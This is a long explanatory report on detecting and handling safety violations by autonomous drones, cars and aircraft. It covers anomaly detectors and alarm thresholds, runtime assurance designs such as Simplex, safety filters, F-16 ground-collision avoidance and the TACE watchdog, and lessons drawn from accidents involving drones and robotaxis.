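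Ten fault-free flights are far too few to measure a detector's false alarm rate. Even if it raised no false alarms in those flights, its true rate could be as high as 26% of flights, at 95% confidence. The ALFA faults are also sudden, so testing on them can't show whether a detector would catch a slow drift in position. Kabaoglu and Sariel have published a much larger collection of 1,396 real flights, including naturally occurring position errors. They note that a team may need hundreds of flights to encounter one such anomaly.

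Detection rates depend heavily on how strongly a fault affects the data. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) compared several detectors on a six-rotor drone with slightly chipped blades. When the threshold was low enough to catch 80% of the damage, an ordinary autoencoder raised false alarms on 41.9% of the healthy data, an autoencoder designed for sequences on 71.3%, and the study's own statistical method on 20.4%. On a four-rotor drone with more obvious propeller damage, the ordinary autoencoder gave a randomly chosen damaged sample a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen healthy one 99.1% of the time.

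Microphones can also supply the data. *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026) measured reconstruction error on the sound of three types of drone, taking account of the manoeuvre each was flying. The detector flagged 90.7% of the samples from drones with cut propellers or deformed motor caps, but it also flagged 29.6% of the normal samples.

### Comparing a picture with familiar ones

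For cameras, engineers often use features, the intermediate numbers that a perception network calculates from a picture. Similar pictures usually have similar features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new picture's features are from those of normal pictures, using the formula described earlier for checking position readings.

Other detectors estimate how uncertain the network's answer is. Ellis and colleagues separate aleatoric uncertainty, which is random variation, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. High epistemic uncertainty suggests that the network learned from few pictures like the current one. The SCOD method estimates epistemic uncertainty by calculating how strongly the training data constrain the network's answer.

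*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) tested both approaches in a driving simulator. Real Teslas had reacted to traffic lights carried on a lorry and braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The researchers staged 49 drives with sights like these, or with something strange in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat. The false signs and lights made the simulated car stop in dangerous places, including the middle of junctions.

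With each threshold set so that 5% of the pictures from 20 ordinary drives would raise an alarm, the Mahalanobis distance caught 48% of the oddities and SCOD caught 30%. The low rates make sense, because a stop sign on a billboard looks much like any other stop sign, and the network correctly identifies it as one. SCOD was better at finding the network's mistakes. With a lower threshold, it caught 80% of them, but also raised an alarm in 46% of the cases where the network was right.

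An excellent test result can be misleading. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained an image detector to separate clean roads from damaged ones, and it did so almost perfectly. The clean and damaged roads came from different image collections, and the researchers concluded that the detector had mainly learned to tell the cameras and locations apart.

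### Asking whether the scene makes sense

A person knows that traffic lights on a lorry are cargo. Elhafsi and colleagues tried to get a language model to make the same judgement. Twice a second, object-detection software listed the objects in the camera image and where they were, and the language model assessed whether any of them might cause the car to make a mistake.

The method caught 92% of the oddities, with false alarms on 22% of ordinary observations. The false alarm rate rose to 46% on ordinary drives past working traffic lights. Many of the errors came from the object detector, which reported billboards where there were none. When the researchers supplied a correct list of objects, the language model caught every oddity and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

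The 92% comes from generous scoring. An oddity counted as caught if the model flagged it at any moment while it was in view, so a model that raised frequent false alarms would catch some by luck. But the researchers scored the Mahalanobis distance in the same way, and it caught far fewer oddities despite raising about three times as many false alarms on the staged drives, so the language model's lead is probably real. However, the language model caught only 9% of the perception network's own mistakes, so it can't replace a method like SCOD.

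Newer vision-language models take the picture directly, so they don't need the separate list. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) tested 32 of these models on whether real road scenes were anomalous. The most accurate was right 85% of the time, while a small open model scored 55%, hardly better than guessing. The researchers then trained the small model on about 4,000 labelled road pictures. On 1,020 test pictures, half of them anomalous, it caught 91% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on about 3% of the normal pictures. Each answer took 0.08 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels 2.3 metres.

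Video has proved harder. Runwal and colleagues tested a different model on practice clips for Britain's hazard perception test for learner drivers. It caught 51 of 66 hazards but also flagged 84 of 180 normal stretches. Each answer took about half a second on a powerful graphics card. A more compressed version of the same model was slightly faster but caught only seven hazards, so engineers need to repeat safety tests even after a change meant only to save computing time.

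### Setting the threshold

All these detectors need a threshold. Conformal calibration sets it using normal runs that played no part in the training. For a 5% false alarm rate and 99 such flights, the steps are:

1. Find the highest anomaly score in each flight.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 95th as the threshold.

If the next normal flight is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places among the others. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores. In general, for *n* flights and a false alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

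Using the highest score in each flight makes the false-alarm limit apply to the whole flight instead of each check. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of learned robot controllers, also limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run, but uses a threshold that changes during the run.

Engineers need at least 999 normal flights to guarantee a false alarm rate of 0.1%. With only the ten fault-free ALFA flights, the lowest rate they can guarantee is one false alarm in 11 flights.

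This guarantee doesn't cover missed faults, and even a detector that produced random scores would meet it. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) addresses this by calibrating a monitor so that it will very probably react if perception fails at any point in a run. The calibration requires recordings with known correct answers, including some in which perception failed.

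### When conditions change

The argument about the 100 places assumes that the new flight could just as well have been one of the 99, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. If all 99 flights took place in summer, winter winds might push more normal flights above the threshold and raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 20%. Elhafsi and colleagues' results include a similar case, with a simpler calibration on single pictures. They set the Mahalanobis threshold for 5% false alarms on ordinary drives, but the rate on the staged drives was 37%, even counting only moments when no oddity was in view.

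*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a method whose guarantee holds as long as conditions differ from the calibration data by no more than a stated amount. Engineers have to know that amount in advance, which is difficult for situations nobody has foreseen. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares this method with an adaptive one that keeps adjusting during operation. The adaptive method handles any change but gives a slightly weaker guarantee.

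*The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) explains that a threshold that adapts to harmless changes also adapts to a slow fault. Suppose the software raises the threshold by 0.95 after each alarm and lowers it by 0.05 after each check without one. When 5% of checks raise an alarm, the rises and falls cancel out. If a fault then pushes the scores up by 0.001 per check, the threshold rises with them, and the alarm rate increases only to 5.1%. After 10,000 checks the scores are 10 points higher, but someone watching the alarm rate would see almost nothing wrong. A navigation filter follows a slow drift in position in much the same way.

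### How many alarms would be real?

Violations are rare, so even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one flight in 10,000 violates a limit, and a detector catches 99% of those flights with false alarms on only 0.1% of normal ones. A million flights include 100 violations, of which the detector catches 99. The other 999,900 flights produce about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

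99 / (99 + 1,000) = 9%

Catching the last violation would barely change this. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference:

| Normal flights with a false alarm | False alarms in a million flights | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

Published tests can understate the share of alarms that would be false on the road, because the tests contain so many anomalies. In Brusnicki and colleagues' test, 97% of the small model's alarms were right, but half of the pictures were anomalous. If only one picture in 1,000 were anomalous on the road, about 3% of the same model's alarms would be right. Runwal and colleagues report that 83% of their model's alarms about road damage in still pictures were right, which they count as meeting their 80% safety target. But 79% of those pictures showed damage,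 so a detector that flagged every picture would have scored 79%. On the video clips, only 38% of the alarms were right.

### What an alarm can justify

An alarm that is right 9% of the time is still valuable, because it raises the estimated probability of a violation from 0.01% to 9%, a factor of about 900. There are about ten false alarms for every real one, so responding is worthwhile if preventing a violation does more than about ten times as much good as a needless response does harm. Slowing down or alerting an operator would often meet that condition.

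Such an alarm usually wouldn't justify flight termination, because that would bring down about 1,000 healthy drones to stop 99 violations, many of which might have harmed nobody. An emergency stop on a freeway is also hard to justify, because a needless stop in fast traffic is one of the dangers the detector is supposed to prevent.

A second check can make a stronger response reasonable. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines a fast detector with a slow one. The fast detector describes the scene in words and compares the description with those from earlier normal flights, which takes about 0.05 seconds on a drone's computer. If none are similar, the slow detector, a large language model, assesses whether the difference matters.

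The researchers tested that judgement on written descriptions of scenes that an air taxi might meet. GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. If it did as well on the 1,099 alarms above, it would confirm 88 of the real alarms and dismiss the other 11. It would also confirm 100 false alarms, so 47% of the confirmed alarms would be real.

The vehicle has to stay safe while it waits for the language model's answer. In tests with the drone, GPT-4 took about 19 seconds and a smaller model took about three. After the fast alarm, Sinha and colleagues' planner therefore keeps the drone within reach of its alternative landing sites, usually by slowing down. In 500 simulated scenarios that allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer, the drone always reached the site the language model chose. A planner that started looking for a route only after the answer arrived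 succeeded 15% of the time.

Some alarms don't need an immediate response in the vehicle. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), a study of engine data, accepts many false alarms because each alarm is meant to prompt an expert review or a closer diagnosis rather than an engine shutdown. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, describe a monitor that would record any driving situation that earlier tests had not covered, so that engineers could add it to later tests and training data. Their project did not build that part.

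### Unusual but safe, ordinary but dangerous

Even a perfect anomaly detector would raise alarms about harmless things, because whether an anomaly is dangerous depends on what the vehicle is about to do. Sinha and colleagues' drone had to land on a red box, with a bicycle tyre, a football and a drill on the ground nearby. These objects didn't affect the landing, but another drone on the box would have.

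A detector can also make the opposite, more serious error of missing a dangerous situation because it looks normal. When Waymo cars moved off too early from behind stopped school buses, the streets and buses were ordinary. Cones across a freeway lane are also common, and a detector trained on plenty of roadworks would be unlikely to flag them. In a separate experiment by Elhafsi and colleagues, a robot arm failed about 30% of the time at a task from its own training, with nothing distracting in view. A detector can also learn to treat a fault as normal. If every drone in a fleet has a slightly worn motor when engineers record the training flights, the wear won't raise the detector's score.

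In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore judge the car's action instead of the scene. A vision-language model processes part of a video clip, stopping 2.5 seconds before the end, and predicts whether a driver should continue, slow down, stop or wait. It then compares this prediction with what the car did. For example, a car should drive past a stop sign pictured on a billboard but not over a fire hose in use.

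On 235 computer-generated clips, the method caught 77% of the wrong actions, with false alarms on 12% of the right ones. When the model judged the video in a single step, it caught 54%, with false alarms on 7%. Results on new scenes could be worse, because the researchers used the same clips to choose part of their prompt from more than 30 versions. In a closely related run, the method caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are the more dangerous mistakes.

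The method is also still too slow to use on the road. In that run it typically took 47 seconds to answer, and a car at 65 mph travels about 1.4 km in that time. It could still be useful for searching a fleet's recordings, for example to find cars that pulled away from a school bus too early.

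## What should take over when something goes wrong?

An alarm prevents a violation only if something acts on it. The crew may be too slow, and the software steering the vehicle may itself be the problem. Runtime assurance therefore lets a monitor override a complex controller or hand control to a simpler one that engineers trust.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known version is the Simplex design. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper on upgrading control software safely. In 2001 Lui Sha applied it to aircraft and described it as "using simplicity to control complexity".

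A Simplex vehicle has two controllers. The complex one steers nearly all the time because it performs better. The simple one may be slow or clumsy, but engineers can test it thoroughly. When the vehicle gets close to an unsafe state, a monitor switches to the simple controller.

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second towards a closed lane, and its simple controller can only brake, at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If detecting the problem and switching takes half a second, the car covers another 10 metres, so the monitor must act at least 60 metres before the closure. The complex controller might have been about to brake anyway, but if the monitor delays the switch to see whether it does, the car may no longer be able to stop in time.

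This design is attractive because its safety argument doesn't depend on the complex controller. However badly the controller behaves, the car stays out of the lane if the measured distance is right, the monitor and switch work, and the brakes perform as the engineers assumed. These conditions are much easier to test than a neural network, but all of them have to hold.

Aniculaesei and colleagues describe a variation called Certified Control, in which the complex controller must supply evidence that each action is safe. The monitor checks the evidence before the action reaches the brakes or steering and can block the action or substitute a safer one.

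### What the aviation standard requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes how to use runtime assurance on aircraft. It applies to any "complex function" that hasn't gone through aviation's usual design checks, including learned software and parts made for cars. The designer surrounds this function with an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and at least one recovery function that can take over.

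According to Nagarajan and colleagues, these trusted parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed without them. The designer saves effort because the trusted parts can be simpler and the complex function can change after approval with less new approval work.

The standard distinguishes the limit the aircraft must not cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the car example, the limit is the edge of the closed lane and the threshold is 60 metres. The recovery function takes over when the car passes the threshold. If the car then crosses the limit anyway, the whole runtime assurance system has failed.

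Control can return to the complex function once the danger has passed. But if the complex function steers straight back to the threshold, the vehicle may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. A designer can prevent this by requiring a larger safety margin for handing control back than for taking it away. The designer also has to set the threshold so that false alarms are acceptably rare, since each one interrupts a normal flight.

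F3269 defines the conditions that the system covers as:

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of conditions in which one recovery function works, and each M is the set in which one monitor works. ∪ means "either" and ∩ means "both". Suppose a drone's only recovery function can hold it still in winds of up to 12 metres a second, and its only monitor works above a height of 20 metres. The system then covers flights above 20 metres in winds of up to 12 metres a second. In a stronger wind, the monitor could detect the problem perfectly, but the system would have no working recovery function to switch to, much as the police drone over Poole could not fly home.

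Nagarajan and colleagues state that a monitor must be able to trigger a suitable recovery. A monitor that detects a failing motor is little help if the only available recovery function needs all the motors, even if both work in the same conditions. This case would count as covered under the formula alone.

The standard requires designers to keep the aircraft within the coverage they have calculated. It also advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

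### The fighter that pulls itself up

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the jets' automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

ASTM uses this kind of system as an example and classes the pilot as the unassured function. Pilots are licensed, but in rare cases they are disoriented or unconscious. When a student pilot in Arizona blacked out during a hard manoeuvre, the system began to level the jet and pull up. The student then came round and pulled up harder.

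By a rough calculation, if an F-16 is diving at 200 metres a second and 30 degrees below the horizon, the system must start the recovery at least 237 metres above the ground. The jet loses 100 metres of height every second, so if rolling level takes a second, the roll uses 100 metres. A 5 g pull then leaves about 4 g to bend the path upwards, in a curve with a radius of v²/(4g), or about 1,020 metres. The jet loses another 137 metres before it is flying level. If the system started the recovery one second after passing the 237-metre limit, the jet would crash.

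The system is designed to act late. Air Combat Command states that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would probably switch off a system that kept taking over.

Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 jets and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 jets and 12 pilots. The totals may differ only because the two organisations stopped counting at different times. Lockheed Martin's page describes the system's June 2019 introduction on the F-35 as upcoming, so the total is probably higher now.

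This is stronger evidence than a staged test because the emergencies were real. But a count of saves doesn't give a success rate. The Laboratory claims the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Even if the system had never failed, 12 saves would show with 95% confidence only that it works at least 78% of the time. A full assessment would also need the number of needless pull-ups.

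The system also has an easier task than a robotaxi's monitor would have. Mountains don't move, so its map stays accurate, whereas a robotaxi's map may not show a lane that closed that morning. Pulling up is also nearly always safer than hitting the ground, but no single manoeuvre is safer for a car in almost every emergency.

### A watchdog between the AI and the autopilot

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) developed Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments (TACE), a watchdog for testing AI pilots. TACE sits between the computer running the AI and the aircraft's autopilot. It checks the AI's commands before they reach the autopilot and sends the aircraft's position, speed and orientation back to the AI (Thuloweit, *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*). If the aircraft breaks a constraint set before the flight, TACE intervenes, according to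 APL.

The Air Force tested TACE on a small, hand-launched drone over three days in February 2019 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. When the drone approached a virtual border, TACE redirected it to a safety area, according to Kucinski in *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system*. A virtual border lets engineers test an intervention in empty airspace, where a failure harms nobody.

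Casem's *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety* reports that in July 2019 the team moved on to a 12-foot jet drone capable of about 250 knots, or 129 metres a second. Speed makes the watchdog's task much harder. At a 30-degree bank, a drone flying that fast has a turn radius of about 2.9 km, compared with 110 metres for the 25-metre-a-second drone in the earlier geofence example, so the watchdog would have to start the turn almost 3 km before the border.

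Lowman and Van Besien (2017) list earlier demonstrations at two military ranges between 2014 and 2016 and also discuss proving the watchdog's safety rules mathematically. The flights show that TACE can redirect a real aircraft, but a watchdog placed above the autopilot depends on the autopilot to carry out its corrections.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex switch replaces the complex controller. A safety filter lets the complex controller keep driving but adjusts any command that would leave too little room to recover. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive while the vehicle has more than enough room to recover.

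For a vehicle that can brake before a boundary, the formula is:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the boundary, v is the speed and a is the maximum braking. The second term is the stopping distance, so h is the distance that would remain if the vehicle immediately braked as hard as possible. For a vehicle 60 metres from the boundary, travelling at 20 metres per second with maximum braking of 4 metres per second squared, h is 60 − 50, or 10 metres.

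The filter limits how fast this reserve may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and the engineer chooses the value of α (alpha). If α is 1 per second, a reserve of 10 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres a second, and a reserve of 1 metre by at most 1 metre a second. The permitted rate falls to zero as the reserve runs out, so h never becomes negative.

To turn this into a braking command, the filter needs to know how braking changes h. The vehicle gets v metres closer to the boundary every second. If it brakes at b, its stopping distance also shrinks, by vb/a metres every second. The rule becomes:

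−v + vb/a ≥ −αh, so b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

With the numbers above, b must be at least 4 × (1 − 10/20), or 2 metres per second squared. The filter therefore raises a braking command of 1 from the planner to 2, but leaves a command of 3 unchanged.

For a car still travelling at 20 metres a second, the minimum braking rises as the boundary gets closer:

| Distance to the boundary (metres) | Reserve h (metres) | Minimum braking (m/s²) |
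|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 0 |
| 65 | 15 | 1 |
| 60 | 10 | 2 |
| 55 | 5 | 3 |
| 50 | 0 | 4 |

A switch that acted at the last possible moment would do nothing until 50 metres and then brake fully. The filter starts earlier and brakes more gently, which is better for passengers and the car behind. With a larger α, it starts later and brakes harder. At 60 metres, an α of 2 requires no braking, while an α of 0.5 requires braking at 3 metres per second squared.

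The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, its true stopping distance is 67 metres. At 60 metres, the filter calculates a 10-metre reserve and commands moderate braking, but even if the car braked fully at once, it would cross the boundary at about 6 metres a second. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car also uses up the whole 10-metre reserve before it starts to slow down.

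For a fixed-wing aircraft, the reserve has to be the room left after a turn, and a suitable formula for that is harder to work out. Yun, Li and Azizan show one way around this, which is to permit only commands that keep a backup manoeuvre available, but it takes computing time. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) offers a formula that gives the adjusted command directly for vehicles whose braking or steering has a fixed maximum.

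*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes barrier functions running on VISTA, a full-size F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight-control software. A jet is a much more demanding test than a simulated car, because its sensors, engine and control surfaces respond with delays that a simple formula leaves out. Engineers would still need many flights in varied conditions, including some with wrong position data, to estimate how often such a filter fails.

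### When the handover causes the crash

Switching controllers can bring down an aircraft. In June 2023, a pilot was flying a Malloy T150 drone manually near Lincoln, in eastern England, when it crossed its geofence and switched to an automated flight mode. The pilot reduced the throttle and switched back to manual. According to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), switching to manual at a low throttle setting caused the loss of control, and the drone hit the ground.

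The geofence had detected the violation and responded. The problem arose on the return to manual control, when the pilot's low throttle setting suddenly applied again. F3269 requires designers to prevent harmful jolts like this when control switches. For example, the software could block the return to manual mode until the pilot's throttle matched the power the motors were already producing. The operator chose to stop using the manual mode.

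A backup can also take over by mistake. The AAIB investigated a Phoenix Wings Orca delivery drone that shut down in the air over Warwickshire in March 2025, on its sixth flight in a row. A second pilot's emergency controller was still set to "disarm" from before take-off. A software bug and a loss of synchronisation between the two pilots led to the shutdown, and the drone fell into woodland. DCRO, the Dutch operators' association, had this kind of accident in mind when it argued that termination systems can make drones less safe.

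### Stop, pull over or fall?

Even a flawless handover helps only if the fallback suits the situation. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Mejias and Roberts, 2026) describes a show with about a thousand drones over Darling Harbour during the Vivid Sydney festival in May 2026. Many drones left formation and almost 90 fell into the water, but nobody was hurt. The article attributes the failure to radio interference but cites no official investigation.

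Falling was acceptable because the organisers had put the show over water. The same fall over the spectators could have killed people. The site therefore protected the public whether or not the drones' own safeguards worked, even when dozens failed at once. A plan that allowed for only one falling drone at a time would have been inadequate, because one source of interference can affect a whole swarm.

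Cars can stop, and stopping is often the safest response. But stopped cars can also block streets, as Waymo robotaxis did in San Francisco in December 2025 when a power cut put out traffic lights. Waymo said its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that some cars had to wait.

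Suppose 20 remote assistants each need a minute to answer a request. Together they can answer 1,200 an hour, so 200 requests spread over an hour are no problem. But if all 200 arrive together, the last car waits ten minutes in the road for an answer. The queue gets longer if the stopped cars hold up others that then ask for help too.

Aniculaesei and colleagues' delivery vehicle has a similar weakness, because only a safety driver, who may be in a remote control centre, can release the brake after an emergency stop. The vehicle's monitor triggers a stop if laser sensors detect an obstacle in a zone ahead, which it calculates from speed and steering angle, or if the camera images are too blurred. The researchers tested the system on a model car and on a full-size vehicle on a test track. Requiring human approval is sensible for one vehicle, but a fleet in thick fog could need hundreds of approvals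 within minutes. The operator could reduce the problem by allowing stopped vehicles to move to the kerb by themselves.

Pulling over can be far worse than staying put, though. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise said in its recall filing that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and that it was programmed to pull over after side impacts.

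Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a minor bump in a busy lane. It was dangerous here because the software misclassified the collision and the car could not detect that someone was underneath it. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay still after a similar crash.

Whether the car should move or stay put after a collision depends on the risk of each. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone is under the car and would be gravely injured if it moved. If staying on a quiet city street has a 0.1% chance of causing an equally grave crash, moving is ten times as dangerous. On a fast freeway at night, staying might carry a 5% risk, so moving would be safer. The car needs a good estimate of both risks, but the collision may damage the sensors it uses to make one. After any collision with a person, a strict rule to stay still until someone has checked under the car is probably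 better than relying on such an estimate.

### Is the trusted layer sound?

Runtime assurance assumes that the simpler layer works. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert. The aircraft is an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside crewed jets. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) gives the cause as an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company carried out a review with the US Air Force, which accepted the software changes and allowed flights to resume on 21 May.

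The fault was in the autopilot, which is separate from the AI pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the AI pilot, which other companies are developing, chooses manoeuvres and passes them to the flight software. The autopilot is part of that flight software and handles the basics of flying. A watchdog between the two, like TACE, could have blocked a bad command from the AI pilot, but it could not have corrected the autopilot's calculation.

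This aircraft's autopilot also contains its protective limits. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president, David Alexander, says engineers "put all the limits on the commands" and then scale them with speed. An error in the assumed weight can make such a limit unsafe. Suppose the software calculates that an aircraft stalls at 100 knots and never lets it fly slower than 110. If the aircraft is 25% heavier than the software assumes, it stalls at about 112 knots, because stall speed grows with the square root of weight. The limit would then permit a stall. General Atomics hasn't stated whether its software made the weight too high or too low, or how the error led to the crash.

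A layer isn't trustworthy just because it is lower down and does a more routine job. Alexander said that the company's standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours, but the YFQ-42A uses a new one for harder manoeuvres, with only about 43 flights. The old autopilot's record is weak evidence of the new one's reliability. Even 43 flawless flights would have been consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 6.7% per flight.

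A smaller accident in England shows how a new function can disable the safeguards around it. On 2 April 2024, Malloy Aeronautics was testing a software update on a T005, a four-motor drone weighing up to 4.5 kg, at White Waltham airfield west of London. The update was meant to let the drone use its camera to follow a target in automatic mode.

The crew had planned to use a geofence, but the drone couldn't receive satellite signals because its extra processing hardware was causing interference. The pilot first intended to cancel. He then learned that a colleague had flown the same test without a geofence, and went ahead because the crew had several ways to end the flight.

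When he selected automatic mode, the drone climbed and veered left. He shouted "kill, kill, kill" and tried to cut the drone's power with his main controller, but nothing happened. He switched to a backup controller, which worked. By then about ten seconds had passed since the throttle surged. A second later the drone hit a parked aeroplane and came to rest under another, about 230 metres from its launch point and 50 metres outside the usual geofence. Nobody was hurt.

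The AAIB (2025) concluded that the flight software had commanded too much throttle in automatic mode. The company had tested the update in a simulator, but the simulator modelled a different drone with less power for its weight and a slower throttle. The software also corrected the error too slowly. It allowed the drone to roll to 60 degrees, twice the limit on the company's larger T150. At a constant height, a drone tilted at 60 degrees accelerates sideways three times as hard as one tilted at 30.

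The kill command failed because the T005's software ignored it when it was sent from the main controller in automatic mode. The command worked in every mode on all the company's other drones. The pilot didn't know about the difference and had received about five minutes of simulator training on flight termination. A second crew member could have ended the flight from another controller but didn't react to the shout in time.

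At White Waltham, the crew was supposed to have more than one independent way to stop the drone, but selecting automatic mode both started the emergency and disabled the pilot's first way of ending it. Anyone who read the software's rules could have predicted this failure. The Airspeeder's kill switch at Goodwood also had no effect, but investigators never found out why.

CHIRP's *Software Coding?*, a commentary from a British charity that collects safety reports, argues that the pilot should have switched automatic mode off as soon as the drone misbehaved. That would at least have made the kill command work. The charity's advisers suspect that the crew didn't think of it because they had prepared to use flight termination for any problem. This is plausible, but this solution relies on a startled pilot choosing the right response within seconds. Making the kill command work in every mode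 is safer, and Malloy has since changed the software to do that.

The crew had tested the kill command on the ground before the flight, and it worked. They can't have tested it from the main controller in automatic mode, because it would have failed. Repeating the test in each flight mode, with the propellers removed, would have taken a few minutes.

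## Who outside the vehicle can notice a violation?

A vehicle can't report its own violation if its position estimate wrongly places it within its limits, or if it hasn't recognised a closed lane, so someone else has to notice. For drones, that could be a traffic management service or a radar operator. For robotaxis, it has mostly been police officers, passengers, people checking camera footage and the company's own engineers.

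### Comparing a flight with its plan

In drone traffic management, the operator files a plan before the flight with a company called a service supplier. The plan lists one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. During the flight, the supplier does conformance monitoring, which means checking whether the drone's position reports fall inside the right block at the right time. If a drone has a block over a river from 10:00 to 10:05 and is still there at 10:06, it is outside its plan even though it is on its route.

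ASTM's standard F3548 describes how suppliers exchange this information. It covers "nonconforming or contingent operations", according to ASTM's *New Standard Will Help Satisfy Traffic Management Requirements for Drones*. Broadly, a flight is nonconforming if it has left its block but the operator expects to bring it back, and contingent if the operator may not be able to. The flight's supplier reports the change to suppliers with flights nearby, so they can warn their operators.

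The standard also includes a slower check of how well many flights collectively keep to their plans. This could reveal an operator whose drones often stray by a few metres, even if no single deviation is serious.

The EU has a similar system called U-space, for areas where drones must use traffic services. Regulation 2021/664 makes network identification compulsory there, so drones report their identity and position throughout the flight. Each country decides whether to require conformance monitoring as well. If it does, the service alerts the operator when the drone departs from its authorised flight by more than a set amount, and also alerts nearby drone operators and air traffic control.

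A drone that follows its plan exactly triggers no conformance alert, even if the plan runs through a closed zone. F3548 has a separate role for distributing information about closures.

### How late is the alert?

The FAA requires suppliers that offer conformance monitoring to submit a test report, but its *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* states that the agency does not expect detailed results. The public therefore can't learn from an approval how many seconds pass between a vehicle crossing a limit and an alert.

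The delay matters because a drone can fly far outside its block before the operator reacts. As a rough example, suppose a drone reports its position once a second, each report takes a second to arrive, and the supplier waits for three reports outside the block to avoid false alarms. If the alert takes another second to reach the operator, up to five seconds have passed since the drone crossed the boundary. If the operator needs five more seconds to react, a drone flying at 25 metres a second could be up to 250 metres past the boundary.

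An onboard geofence is better at preventing a violation because it can act before the drone reaches the boundary, but the outside alert is more useful to other aircraft. If a helicopter is 3 km from the drone and the two are closing at 75 metres a second, they are 40 seconds apart, so an alert after five seconds leaves the pilot 35 seconds to turn away.

Engineers could measure the real delay by flying a drone out of its block over empty land while a separate tracker records when it crosses the boundary. They would also need to know how often the drone traffic service fails. ResilienX's *Security and Performance Monitoring for UTM Ecosystems* describes software that monitors the health and performance of these services.

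### When the drone reports a wrong position, or none

Many drones also have to broadcast their identity and position by short-range radio, along with the position of the operator or the take-off point. This remote identification helps a police officer find the pilot of a drone over a stadium, but the officer needs another way to know whether the drone is allowed to be there.

Conformance monitoring and remote identification both normally use the drone's own position estimate, so in the earlier example of a slow drift in satellite positioning, both would have shown the drone inside its boundary when it was about 250 metres outside.

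| Method | If the drone reports a wrong position | If the drone reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance monitoring | May show the drone inside its plan | Shows that a flight has gone quiet, but not where it is |
| Remote identification | Shows the drone in the wrong place | Shows nothing |
| Radar | Measures the position independently | Can still detect the drone if it is close enough and in view |

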